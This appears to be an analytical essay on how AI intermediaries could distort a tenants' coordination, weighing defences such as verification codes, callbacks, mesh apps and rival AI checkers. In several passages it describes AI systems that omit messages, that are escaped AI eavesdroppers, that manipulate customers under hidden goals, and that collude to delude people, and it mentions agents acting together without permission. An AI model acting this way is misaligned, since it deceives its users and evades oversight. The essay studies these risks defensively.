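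People used face-to-face contact to restore digital channels as well as to replace them. Volunteers installed tools for neighbours, passed files along and set up servers. Filterwatch reports that satellite terminals connected thousands of people and that a messaging app running over domestic infrastructure served hundreds of thousands. Much of the app's use probably came after mid-January, when the authorities began restoring the domestic network, which they had also shut down. In a survey about the June 2025 shutdown, 76% of respondents said they had helped others in some way.

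The economic cost of a blackout does not reliably limit how long it lasts. Filterwatch cites an estimated loss of 5 trillion tomans a day in January and considers this one reason the authorities restored some services. But *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) identifies a second nationwide shutdown that lasted 86 days, from 1 March to 26 May. *Why has Iran lifted the internet blackout now?* (Raleigh, 2026) instead treats the whole period since January as one blackout. An AI that removed only selected messages would leave shops and banks working, so its controller would face little of this cost.

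Such selective control could also be harder to detect. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that during the 2026 shutdowns, Iran's networks kept announcing 80–88% of their blocks of internet addresses to the outside world while discarding the traffic, so monitoring that relied only on these announcements missed the shutdowns. The tenants are unlikely to notice a few missing sentences if specialists can mistake a network that is down for one that works.

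### How far meetings can reach

In six and a half hours, Ana could knock on thirty-nine doors and spend ten minutes at each. A city has too many people for her to visit them all or gather them in a lobby, but they can hold small meetings that each send a delegate to a higher meeting. With twenty people in every meeting, five levels would represent 3.2 million people.

Delegates are intermediaries too, and they forget, soften or misreport what they hear. A proposal made in one local meeting has to pass through four delegates on the way up and four on the way down to reach all the others. If each passes it on accurately 90% of the time, it arrives intact 43% of the time. Written copies would improve this greatly, but they could be found at a checkpoint.

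Distance makes the problem worse. During the Iranian blackout, the BBC received most of its testimony from larger cities, where more people had satellite terminals, and little from the small towns where many of the early deaths occurred. A person can carry news out of such a town, but the situation may have changed by the time she returns with an answer.

Meetings are also vulnerable to coercion. A landlord can refuse to renew the leases of tenants who attended, and armed forces can close a square. An online message can still reach people who are afraid to be seen together.

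Finally, many meetings depend on the channels they are supposed to replace. The Egyptian organisers used Facebook to get people to their meetings, and the tenants would probably announce a lobby meeting in the group chat. An AI that left the announcement out of its summaries of the chat could keep most people away without controlling anything said in the lobby. Meeting on a fixed date, such as the first Sunday of every month, would remove the need for an announcement.

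### Devices that bring AI into the room

People now bring AI into conversations that used to have no intermediary. Camera glasses, such as Meta's Ray-Bans, can record what the wearer sees and hears. Some earbuds, including Apple's AirPods, can translate speech as the wearer listens. Note-taking software transcribes meetings and writes up the decisions.

A single recording device lets an outside system read what people say at a meeting. If each person has a 5% chance of wearing a device that is recording, the chance of at least one recording is 34% with eight people and 87% with forty. Large meetings, which are the best at creating common knowledge, are therefore the hardest to keep private. Tenants who suspect that the landlord will hear a recording may also say less, even if nobody is making one.

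A translating earbud can change what a person hears. Suppose Mrs Duarte speaks only Portuguese, and Ana says that everyone will refuse on the first of the month. The earbud translates this as a suggestion that they might refuse later in the year, and Mrs Duarte nods. The other tenants see her nod and wrongly believe she has agreed to refuse on the first, and seeing each other makes them more confident of it. Banning the earbud would be a poor solution, because without it she might not have been able to take part in the meeting. Playing the translation through a loudspeaker would let a bilingual neighbour catch the mistake.

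Note-takers matter most after the meeting, because tenants who missed it will learn what happened from the notes, and in a month those who attended may rely on them too. If the group decided to refuse but the note-taker writes only that it "discussed" refusing, people relying on the notes won't know that it made a decision. Somebody can prevent this by reading the decision aloud and writing it down before people leave.

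AI now also helps produce accounts of what people do in the street. The UK government used AI to help prepare its bulletin on the Iranian protests, and a human editor reviewed the AI-assisted parts. Officials use such bulletins as evidence when they decide asylum claims. The monitoring group NetBlocks warned that, inside Iran, the lack of online information was amplifying AI fakes and pro-government accounts. Even people who avoid AI when they talk to each other may depend on it to learn about events elsewhere.

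### Meetings without devices

One proposal in the discussion of AI risk is that decision-makers should have rooms where no AI can listen. The concern is an AI that has escaped its developer's control and can break into phones and cameras. That AI would know what people were planning and could concentrate on its next moves. In the proposal's analogy, one chess player sees the whole board while the other sees only her own pieces and her opponent's pawns. If people planned in secure rooms like those governments use for classified material, the AI would have to prepare for several possible plans.

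This would be a sensible precaution against eavesdropping. It is cheaper than most defences against such a system, and governments already know how to run these rooms. It would also help against a human controller who was reading officials' messages.

Meeting in person does less to protect against false information that people bring with them. Ministers who have spent the week reading briefings written by a compromised AI will still discuss a false picture, even in private. Some of them would need to bring evidence they had gathered another way, such as by visiting a site or questioning an engineer in person. Meeting in person also doesn't protect a decision when it is passed on to others. If the group decides to shut down a data centre, somebody has to tell the staff there, who need a reason to believe that the order is real. A messenger they already know would be better than a phone call,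 although she would have to travel there.

A system that tracks phones may also detect the meeting itself. If ten officials' phones go offline at the same hour, the system can infer that the officials are probably together. Holding device-free meetings every month, even when there is nothing secret to discuss, would make an emergency meeting harder to spot. The participants would also know each other before they needed to trust each other.

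A few officials who can plan against a rogue AI without leaving a record can also plan against the public. The people they represent learn nothing from a meeting they can't see, so private agreement among leaders can't replace the public events that let large groups coordinate.

For ordinary groups, agreeing on a fallback in advance is probably more useful than having a secure room. Ahmed Samih, who ran a human rights organisation in Cairo, told Gerbaudo that he had prepared a plan for the day the government cut the internet and mobile phones. Other activists had set meeting points well before the protests. While their chat still works, the tenants could agree to meet in the lobby at seven on any evening when something about the chat seems wrong.

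## Phone calls and direct messages as a second check

A neighbour who doubts a summary of Ana's proposal can ring her and ask what she wrote. This works if the call reaches Ana, he can tell it's her, and nothing changes her words on the way. Cryptographers have an exact version of this check, in which the second channel only needs to carry a few digits.

### Comparing a short code

Two phones can set up a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to, but the exchange doesn't verify whose phone is on the other end. An interceptor can therefore set up one key with Ana and another with her neighbour Ben. He decrypts each message, reads or changes it, and encrypts it again for the other person. Ana and Ben see what looks like a normal encrypted conversation.

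Suppose Ana wants to send Ben her public key, the half of her encryption key pair that anyone may see. Vaudenay (2005), in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings*, showed how they can catch someone who tampers with it. Ana and Ben compare a string of 20 bits, about as long as a six-digit number.

1. Ana's phone picks a random 20-bit string. It sends Ben the key and a *commitment* to the string, which works like a sealed envelope: Ben can't read the string yet, and Ana can't change it.
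2. Ben's phone picks its own random string and sends it to Ana.
3. Ana's phone opens the commitment, so Ben's phone learns her string.
4. Each phone combines the two strings into one, writing 1 wherever their bits differ and 0 wherever they match. Ana reads the result to Ben, who compares it with the one on his screen.

An interceptor who wants Ben to accept a false key has to send Ben his own commitment before he sees Ben's string, and has to send Ana a string before she reveals hers. Whichever he does first, he makes his last choice before he knows both honest strings, so the two results match only by luck, with a chance of 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Without the commitment, he could see both honest strings first and choose his own so that the results match every time.

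That figure is for a single attempt. Vaudenay calculates that an attacker who could start about a thousand exchanges with each side would have a fair chance of a match, so he recommends around 50 bits for large networks of machines. Two people reading codes to each other would notice the mismatches long before an attacker could make that many attempts.

Vaudenay assumes that the interceptor can't alter what Ana says over the second channel, but can delay, drop or replay it. An interceptor who can't imitate Ana could still play Ben an old voicemail in which she cancels a meeting. A live call is safer, because Ana can hear that Ben is listening and has understood.

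*ZRTP* (Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas, 2011) describes a protocol that uses the same idea for internet calls. The phones exchange a commitment, agree on a key and display a short string, which the callers read to each other. They do this over the call they are checking, so the only separate channel is the sound of their voices. *Exchanging Keys with Authentication and Identity Protection for Secure Voice Communication* (2022) reports an automated proof that comparing strings this way protects a call even when the attacker controls the whole network. The proof assumes that the callers can identify each other by voice.

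The encrypted messaging app Signal uses a 60-digit *safety number* derived from both users' keys. Two contacts can scan it from each other's screens or read it out over the phone. It has to be long because the phones skip the commitment step, and without that step an interceptor could search in advance for a key that produces the right digits for a shorter number.

Many people never compare these codes. Zimmermann and colleagues planned for callers who are "too lazy to bother" by having each phone save some key material and mix it into the next call's key. An interceptor who missed the first call then can't intercept a later one undetected. Signal warns users when a contact's safety number changes, but the number also changes when the contact reinstalls the app, so people learn to ignore the warning.

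### How many people need to check

A few people who check can protect many others. If an interceptor tampers with n conversations, and each pair of people has a chance f of checking, his chance of escaping detection is (1 − f)^n. Suppose he tampers with Ana's conversations with all thirty-nine other households, and each has a 10% chance of checking. His chance of escaping detection is 1.6%. The same calculation applies to neighbours who ring Ana to ask whether a summary is right.

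But if the controller tampers with only one conversation, he goes undetected 90% of the time. An AI that has read the tenants' messages could also work out which tenants never check and target them. The formula also assumes that a tenant who finds a discrepancy recognises it as tampering and can convince the others. Occasional checks therefore work well against tampering across a whole building, but poorly when the controller targets a single tenant.

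### Cloned voices

Inexpensive software can now imitate a particular person's voice. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call imitating President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the recording, using a service that costs as little as $5 a month.

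Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people with the same service. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips came from the same person, without mentioning that some voices were artificial. The median listener said "same" for every pair of real clips from one speaker, for 83% of pairs that combined a real clip with a clone of that speaker, and for 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners, who knew that some voices were artificial, identified clones correctly 61% of the time.

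Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, found that listeners were also less sure of real voices. They collected judgments from 1,290 people on recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners judged two recordings to be of the same person 69% of the time when both were real recordings of one speaker, 59% when one was real and the other was a clone, and 26% when they were real recordings of different speakers.

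Suppose Ben thinks a caller is equally likely to be Ana or an impostor, and then decides that the voice is Ana's. Based on these figures, the chance that the caller is Ana rises from 50% to 73% if an impostor would have had to use his own voice, but only to 54% if he would have used a clone of hers.

Ben may do better than this, because he has known Ana for years. In 78% of Tang and Groh's judgments, the listener didn't correctly name the speaker, and earlier research suggests that people match familiar voices more accurately. But the little evidence on clones of familiar voices is discouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it correctly in only 37% of cases. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) staged scam calls between seven pairs of relatives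 or friends, using a cloned voice and a trusted number, and found the combination highly persuasive. Seven pairs are too few to estimate how often such a call would work.

Clones can also make people doubt real voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played the same forty human recordings to two groups of fifty listeners. The group that heard them mixed with generic artificial voices judged 81% of the human recordings to be human. The group that heard them mixed with clones judged only 62% to be human, slightly more than the 58% for the clones.

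The same doubt may be spreading outside the laboratory. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 online listening game with 1,768 players and newer voice generators. Players spotted 71% of the fakes, almost the same as before, but their accuracy on real voices fell from 73% to 64%. The players chose to take part, and the two studies used different recordings, so a change in attitudes may not explain all of the drop. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice-generation software.

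Suppose one call in a hundred from "Ana" is fake, and her neighbours judge calls the way these players judged clips. They would catch 71% of the fakes but also suspect 36% of the real calls, so only about 2% of the calls they suspected would be fake. People are probably less suspicious when they aren't playing a game about fakes. Even so, a landlord might be able to weaken the phone as a channel without cloning anyone's voice, by spreading a rumour that somebody is faking Ana's calls.

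Practice helps a little. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who were told the right answer after each clip, improved from 67% accuracy in their first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen, and levelled off after about twenty. Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5% of the time, but they warn that such detectors often fail on audio from generators they weren't trained on. A detector built into a phone would also be another AI intermediary, because it would determine which of Ana's calls came with a warning.

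### Callbacks and code words

Ben can avoid having to judge whether the voice is Ana's by hanging up and calling her on a number he already has. A scammer can easily make Ben's phone display Ana's number, but Ben's return call still goes to Ana. Callbacks work well against an outsider but less well against a phone company, a government that can give it orders, or software on Ben's own phone, because each could affect where the call goes.

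Phone companies in some countries also sign calls digitally to show that the displayed number is genuine. The signature doesn't verify who is speaking, so an AI agent calling from Ana's phone would pass this check.

The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no immediate defence except a code word agreed within the family. The tenants could choose one in the lobby. It shouldn't be a pet's name or anything else that appears in their chat, since an AI with access to the chat could find it there.

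A code word doesn't stop an interceptor who stays on the line. When Ben asks for the word, the interceptor can pass the question to the real Ana, pass her answer back, and then change her next sentence. The word shows that Ana is at the other end, but not that her words arrive unchanged. Vaudenay's string avoids this problem because the phones tie it to the key they are checking.

Tenants could do something similar on paper. Ana gives each neighbour a different card with two random words on it, one meaning the refusal is going ahead and the other meaning it's off. On the day, she rings each neighbour and says one of their words. An interceptor who hears "walnut" doesn't know what it means or what the other word is, so he can block the call but can't reverse the message. Each card works only once, and anyone who photographs it can forge the message.

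### Encryption and the AI on the phone

*End-to-end encryption* scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so the phone company and the app's operator can't read it in transit. They also can't alter it without the phones detecting the change. They can still delay or drop the message, and they can usually see who is contacting whom.

This protection covers a message only while it travels between the two devices. Ana's message is readable on her phone before encryption, so a drafting tool can soften it there. It is readable again on Ben's phone after decryption, where a summariser can leave out the date. Their safety numbers would still match, because neither tool changes the keys. The OpenAI plugin that searches a Mac user's messages and drafts replies also works on readable text.

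Apple's notification summaries showed that such a tool can go wrong by accident. In December 2024, they turned a BBC news alert into a false report that Luigi Mangione, who was charged with killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended summaries for news apps the following month. The BBC could compare the summary with its own headline, and many people had received the same alert. A bad summary of Ana's message would be harder to catch, because it might appear on only one neighbour's screen and Ana would never see it.

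Changing apps may not help if the phone's operating system summarises notifications from every app, because even encrypted apps then share one intermediary. Ben can avoid the summary by opening the original message, but this won't show him what a drafting tool on Ana's phone changed. He has to ask Ana about that, preferably in person or on a device that runs different software.

### AI in the call

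A phone call used to be harder to alter than a message because someone had to imitate the speaker live. Phones now come with AI that takes part in calls, usually for good reasons.

Google and Apple both offer call screening, in which an automated voice asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before the phone's owner decides whether to answer. This stops many scams, but it also screens a tenant from the landlord's other building who is calling Ben for the first time. If the screener labels her call as a sales pitch, Ben will probably ignore it, and neither of them will know that the label kept them from speaking.

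Live translation changes the words a listener hears. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, can translate a call into another language in a synthetic voice that resembles the speaker's. This is pleasant for a family that speaks two languages, but it undermines the voice check. Mrs Duarte would hear a voice like Ana's say words Ana never said, and she couldn't judge the translation by recognising the voice. Ana could ask her to repeat the date and the plan, but the answer would come back through the same translator. As with the earbud, they would need a bilingual neighbour to catch a mistake.

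Call summaries cause the same trouble as meeting notes.

A voice agent can take a call in a person's place. Suppose Ana rings thirty-nine households to confirm the plan, and in ten of them an agent answers, says "Thanks, I'll pass that on" and writes a note. Ana may count all thirty-nine as informed. On an ordinary call, she can tell from Ben's pauses and questions that he has understood, but an agent can produce similar ones without Ben hearing anything. Asking to speak to Ben himself would help, unless the agent is allowed to use his voice.

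Even perfect calls build common knowledge slowly. After Ana has called everyone, each neighbour knows the plan but has only her word that the others know it. It would take 780 calls for every household to speak to every other. A conference call would work better if each person speaks and the others recognise them.

### Separate services that fail together

Calls, texts and apps can seem like separate channels but run on the same equipment. On 8 July 2022 a maintenance error at Rogers, one of Canada's three big phone companies, brought down the core of its network. Its mobile, home phone and internet services all depended on that core, so a household that bought all three from Rogers lost them together. Some customers couldn't reach emergency services, and Rogers's own engineers had trouble reaching one another. Debit payments failed across the country, even for customers of other phone companies,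 because the payment network Interac relied on Rogers.

During the Rogers outage, customers of its rivals Bell and Telus could still call each other, and shops could still take cash. A household with one Rogers phone and one Bell phone was therefore better prepared than one with three Rogers services. Adding a fourth Rogers service would not have changed q in the common-cause formula. Copper lines used to keep home phones more separate from the internet, but phone companies are retiring them.

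Apps from different companies can share a supplier too. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted Signal, Snapchat and many other services that ran on computers there. Tenants who had moved from Snapchat to Signal for safety would have had problems with both apps that morning. Ordinary phone calls and texts generally kept working.

The Amazon outage also shows that whether two channels are independent depends on what a controller wants to do. Amazon's fault could interrupt Signal, but Amazon couldn't read or rewrite the Signal messages on its computers because they were encrypted. Someone who controlled those computers could therefore have withheld messages on both apps, but couldn't have forged them on both. If neither app had been encrypted, the controller could also have forged messages on both.

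An outage also shows which services depend on the same network. Anyone who controlled the core of Rogers's network could have interfered with all the services that failed together in Canada that day.

### Passing messages from phone to phone

When networks fail, some apps can send messages directly between nearby phones over Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects headphones. In a *mesh*, each phone passes on messages for the others, so a text can travel much further than one phone's signal. Briar and Bitchat can use Bluetooth this way, without a phone company or internet connection. They can carry short texts such as "lobby at seven", but are much less suitable for video or live calls.

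The main limit is range, which for Bluetooth is often only tens of metres indoors because walls and bodies weaken the signal. If each hop covers 30 metres, a message needs at least 100 hops to cross three kilometres. Every hop depends on a phone running the app, so a gap such as an empty park can stop the message.

Percolation theory gives a rough estimate of how many users a city would need. If users are scattered at random over a flat area, each needs about 4.5 others within range on average before messages can spread across the area. In a random network the threshold is only one link per person, but it is higher here because links between nearby phones are heavily clustered. With a range of 30 metres, this takes about 1,600 users per square kilometre, or 16% of the people in a city with 10,000 residents per square kilometre. With a range of 100 metres, which is more realistic in the open,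 it takes only 1.4% of them.

Real users gather in some streets and are missing from others, rather than being scattered at random, so a city could pass these thresholds and still have gaps. People can close some of the gaps by walking if the app stores messages and passes them on when another phone comes within range, but those messages travel only as fast as the person carrying them.

A mesh therefore works best in a dense crowd, where people could also spread a message by talking. It's still useful there because a text can cross a square without people rephrasing it along the way. It also suits the tenants, since a handful of phones can cover their building, but it does little to connect towns.

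A mesh doesn't solve the problem of trust either. Anyone in the square can send a message signed "Ana", so her neighbours need to already have her key to verify it, ideally scanned from her screen. An AI on the phone can still read or summarise the text after it arrives. People also have to install the app before the network fails, since most can't download it without a connection.

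## Rival AI vendors as a second opinion

Ben has four hundred unread messages in the tenants' chat, so he can't ring Ana about each one. But he can copy the chat into another company's assistant and ask for a second summary. If the app's summary lists twelve pledges and the new one lists twenty-five, he knows within a minute that at least one is wrong, and he can count the pledges himself.

The other assistant can't find the pledges missing from the app's summary unless Ben gives it the original messages. The check therefore works only if the app lets him copy messages out or lets a rival's assistant read them. It also gives another company a record of who is organising.

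A rival's assistant could also warn Ben when a message is trying to manipulate him. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings with 488 people who asked for advice from an AI with a hidden, harmful goal. For some of them, an interface highlighted manipulative wording, explained the tactic and described the incentive behind it. This group's beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's goal than those of people who saw no warnings. The researchers built both the manipulative AI and the interface, so the result shows how much a good warning helps, but not how often a rival's assistant would give one.

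### Competition as a safeguard

AI vendors have a commercial reason to expose each other. A vendor that caught a competitor's app dropping pledges could advertise the fact, and that risk might deter the competitor from trying.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument. Even if every vendor's AI has goals that differ from the user's, competition among them can serve the user as well as a perfectly aligned AI would. The main condition is that some weighted average of the vendors' goals is close to the user's.

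Suppose one vendor earns money from landlords and its assistant overstates the risk of refusing, while another sells legal services to tenants and its assistant understates it. The tenants' interests lie between the two, so some weighted average of the vendors' goals can match them. If both vendors earn their money from landlords, no weighted average can, and adding a third vendor of the same kind wouldn't help.

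*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users and vendors with different goals. It assumes that vendors can tailor their AI to each user and commit to rules for how it will converse. Real vendors change their assistants often, and a tenant couldn't easily tell whether a vendor had kept such a commitment.

Exposing a competitor also requires evidence that people can understand. In the discussion of Christiano's story, a commenter asked why a security AI wouldn't earn a reward by reporting the systems taking over the cameras. Christiano replied that if people could understand the evidence, they would train AI systems to explain such risks to them. His story assumes plans so complicated that people can't see the harm even after someone points out every possible catch. A missing pledge is much simpler to prove, because Ben can compare the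 summary with the chat. A slight change of emphasis across four hundred messages would be harder to prove.

### Whether a defender can recognise manipulation

In his exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano defended message filters by arguing that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. Suppose an attacker's AI writes a hundred drafts, predicts how each would affect Ben, and sends the one most likely to stop him from refusing. An equally capable AI on Ben's side can make the same prediction when the message arrives, then block the message or explain the error to him.

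The argument is strongest if Ben's AI has all the information the attacker has. It can then predict any push the attacker can predict, and allow for it when estimating what Ben would think after careful reflection.

Wei Dai's objection concerns questions that people have no agreed way to settle. Ben's assistant can check the lease to see whether the landlord gave enough notice, but it can't look up whether it's fair to ask Mrs Duarte to risk eviction for everyone else's benefit. If an attacker talked Ben into a mistaken answer, his AI might not be able to recognise the mistake without knowing which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth on philosophical questions, and nobody has worked that out.

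Christiano described one way such an attack could work. The attacker's AI drafts several messages that a real neighbour might write, then sends the one that most discourages refusal. Ben's AI can tell that the message discourages refusal, but it never sees the discarded drafts, so it can't tell whether someone chose the message for that reason.

Suppose the AI watches for messages in the most discouraging tenth of what a neighbour would naturally write. An honest message has a 10% chance of falling in that tenth. If an attacker writes ten drafts and sends the most discouraging one, the chance is 65%. One such message is weak evidence of an attack, but the attacker is about 275 times as likely as a typical honest neighbour to send three in a row. Christiano expected a defender to notice the pattern after a few messages.

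However, a neighbour who has honestly decided that the refusal is a mistake will also send three discouraging messages in a row. To distinguish her from the attacker, Ben's AI would have to judge whether her reasons are good, which brings back Wei Dai's problem. Christiano thought this difficulty could arise only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and Ben and his AI don't, or when Ben wants to defer to a process that involves other people. Both situations are common in a building of forty households. For example, only Mrs Duarte knows how she would manage if evicted.

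A recent experiment gives the parity argument mixed support. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models advise customers, sometimes with a hidden goal from the business. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the business's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so.

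Jiang and colleagues then tested whether other AI systems could recognise this kind of exploitation from the reply alone. General-purpose models not trained for the task averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, though they were much smaller than the models that wrote the replies. Recognising manipulation therefore didn't require a more capable AI, but a rival's ordinary assistant may still be bad at it.

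The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability they had not been trained on. They also struggled to tell whether a push came from the business when the business had told its model to hide the goal. They scored 53 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, though training on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84.

### When both assistants miss the same distortion

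Suppose two assistants each miss 20% of distortions. If their misses are independent, 4% of distortions get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second assistant misses 60% of the distortions that the first one missed, 12% get past both (0.2 × 0.6). Consulting the second assistant still reduces the share of missed distortions from 20% to 12%, but that is three times the share Ben would expect if he assumed independence.

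In this example, the correlation between the two assistants' misses is 0.5. More generally, if each assistant misses a share m of distortions and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is m² + r·m(1 − m). With m = 20%, both miss 4% of distortions if r = 0. If r = 1, both miss 20%, so the second assistant adds nothing.

The formula assumes that nobody designs the distortions to get past the second assistant. A controller who can buy access to that assistant could try different wordings until one passes. If each wording independently has a 20% chance of passing, he has an 89% chance of finding one within ten attempts. This trial and error works even if the two assistants' errors are independent. It is harder if the tenants use many different assistants, because the same wording has to pass all of them.

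### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.

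Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably weak by any fair standard, so shared error explains only part of the difference. But adding vendors gave applicants fewer new chances than it would have if the vendors had judged independently.

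Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If they were independent and each had 90% accuracy, they would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025) corrected for this by measuring how much more often models agreed than independent models of the same accuracy would. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when different developers had built them.

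Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. If Ben asks an assistant to check a summary written by a similar AI, the assistant may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

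Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers estimated that the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. If two assistants each missed 20% of distortions and their errors had this correlation, 13% of distortions would be missed by both.

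Forecasting errors were even more alike in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1–0.3 typically found among people.

When models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The last figure is more encouraging for Ben, who can treat disagreement as a reason to check the original instead of taking a vote. For example, he should read the lease if fourteen assistants tell him the landlord gave enough notice and one disagrees.

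Agreement between models can be good evidence when a question has a definite answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 difficult science questions and none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six were grading errors. These figures may not carry over to questions with less definite answers, such as what a summary should have emphasised.

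Answers to open-ended requests are harder to compare. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. Two models from different companies used some of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that answers to the same request naturally resemble each other. They found that 20–32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also passed the main similarity threshold of 0.8. The pairs in the original research passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither team compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues also made the answers more varied by changing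 the prompt. Ben might therefore get more ideas by asking one assistant for six different plans than by asking six assistants for one plan each.

Ben also can't find an independent assistant just by looking for one whose answers seem different. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models and found that how similar their answers were in meaning hardly predicted which models would fail together on ten sets of test questions. Shared patterns in the order of the text, measured with a compression program, were a better predictor. Shared failure was 48% lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar. However, the overall relationship was modest, and few people would run such a test before choosing an assistant.

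### Why models from different companies err alike

AI companies train their models on much of the same text from the web, and more of the web is now written by AI. Some also train on other models' answers, which can pass on those models' mistakes. Companies use similar methods to train models from feedback, and if the people or models rating the answers prefer the same things at each company, the companies' models will learn similar habits.

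Researchers don't yet know how much each cause matters. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests shared data and AI-written training data only as possible explanations. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes converged more strongly among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the feedback explanation. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with the same feedback method, the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so that method alone probably doesn't explain the high correlations among leading models.

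Two products may use the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Other connections are public. Microsoft's Copilot has used OpenAI's models, so a tenant who checks ChatGPT against Copilot may be consulting the same model twice.

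### Shared error and shared purpose

All these measurements concern unintended errors. Two assistants might overlook Mrs Duarte's pledge because she wrote it in Portuguese slang, and the next mistake could just as easily hurt the landlord. A model with different training might catch such errors.

But the companies behind the two assistants might both have a reason to hide the pledge. They might sell services to landlords, or a government might order them to leave out calls for a rent strike. The two models could then omit the same pledge even if they made completely different mistakes on every test, so a low error correlation doesn't protect against this.

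Even fierce competitors can sell models with nearly identical blind spots. Either company might want to expose deliberate tampering by the other, but its model could still miss the same accidental omissions. The tenants would do best with a checker that runs on a different model and has an owner with different interests.

The AI systems might also develop a shared purpose of their own. In Christiano's story, AI systems compete constantly, as when the marketing AIs of two burger chains fight over customers. But he expected that if many of them benefited from people being deluded, they would tend to bring that about, perhaps without any explicit agreement. AI agents from a single developer have acted together without permission during testing, but there is no publicly known case of agents from rival vendors doing so.

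### Models on people's own computers

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download. Ben could run one on his laptop with the internet switched off. The developer couldn't then read his chat or change his copy of the model, even if a government ordered it to.

There is some evidence that these models are also more independent in their errors. Hossain and colleagues compared six leading commercial models with five small open-weight ones. The average error correlation between a commercial model and an open-weight one was 0.07. But the open-weight models were right 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the commercial ones.

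The table applies these figures to Ben's problem. It assumes that the app's own AI misses 20% of distortions. It also assumes that the results for choosing between two answers carry over to spotting distortions, which nobody has tested.

| Ben's second assistant | Misses by itself | Correlation with the app's AI | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent rival | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Leading rival | 20% | 0.56 | 13% |
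| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 8% |

The small model misses more distortions by itself than the leading rival does, but leaves fewer undetected when Ben uses it alongside the app's AI. It would also raise many false alarms. If 5 of every 100 messages are distorted and the model wrongly flags 34% of honest ones, it would flag about 3 distorted messages and 32 honest ones per 100. Ben would probably soon stop paying attention to its warnings.

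A better open-weight model would raise fewer false alarms, but it might also be less independent of the leading commercial models. Hossain and colleagues tested five open-weight models, all small and relatively old. More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so newer ones may share more errors with the commercial models, especially if their developers trained them on those models' answers.

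Running several small models doesn't solve this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, thirty estimates from different models contain about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

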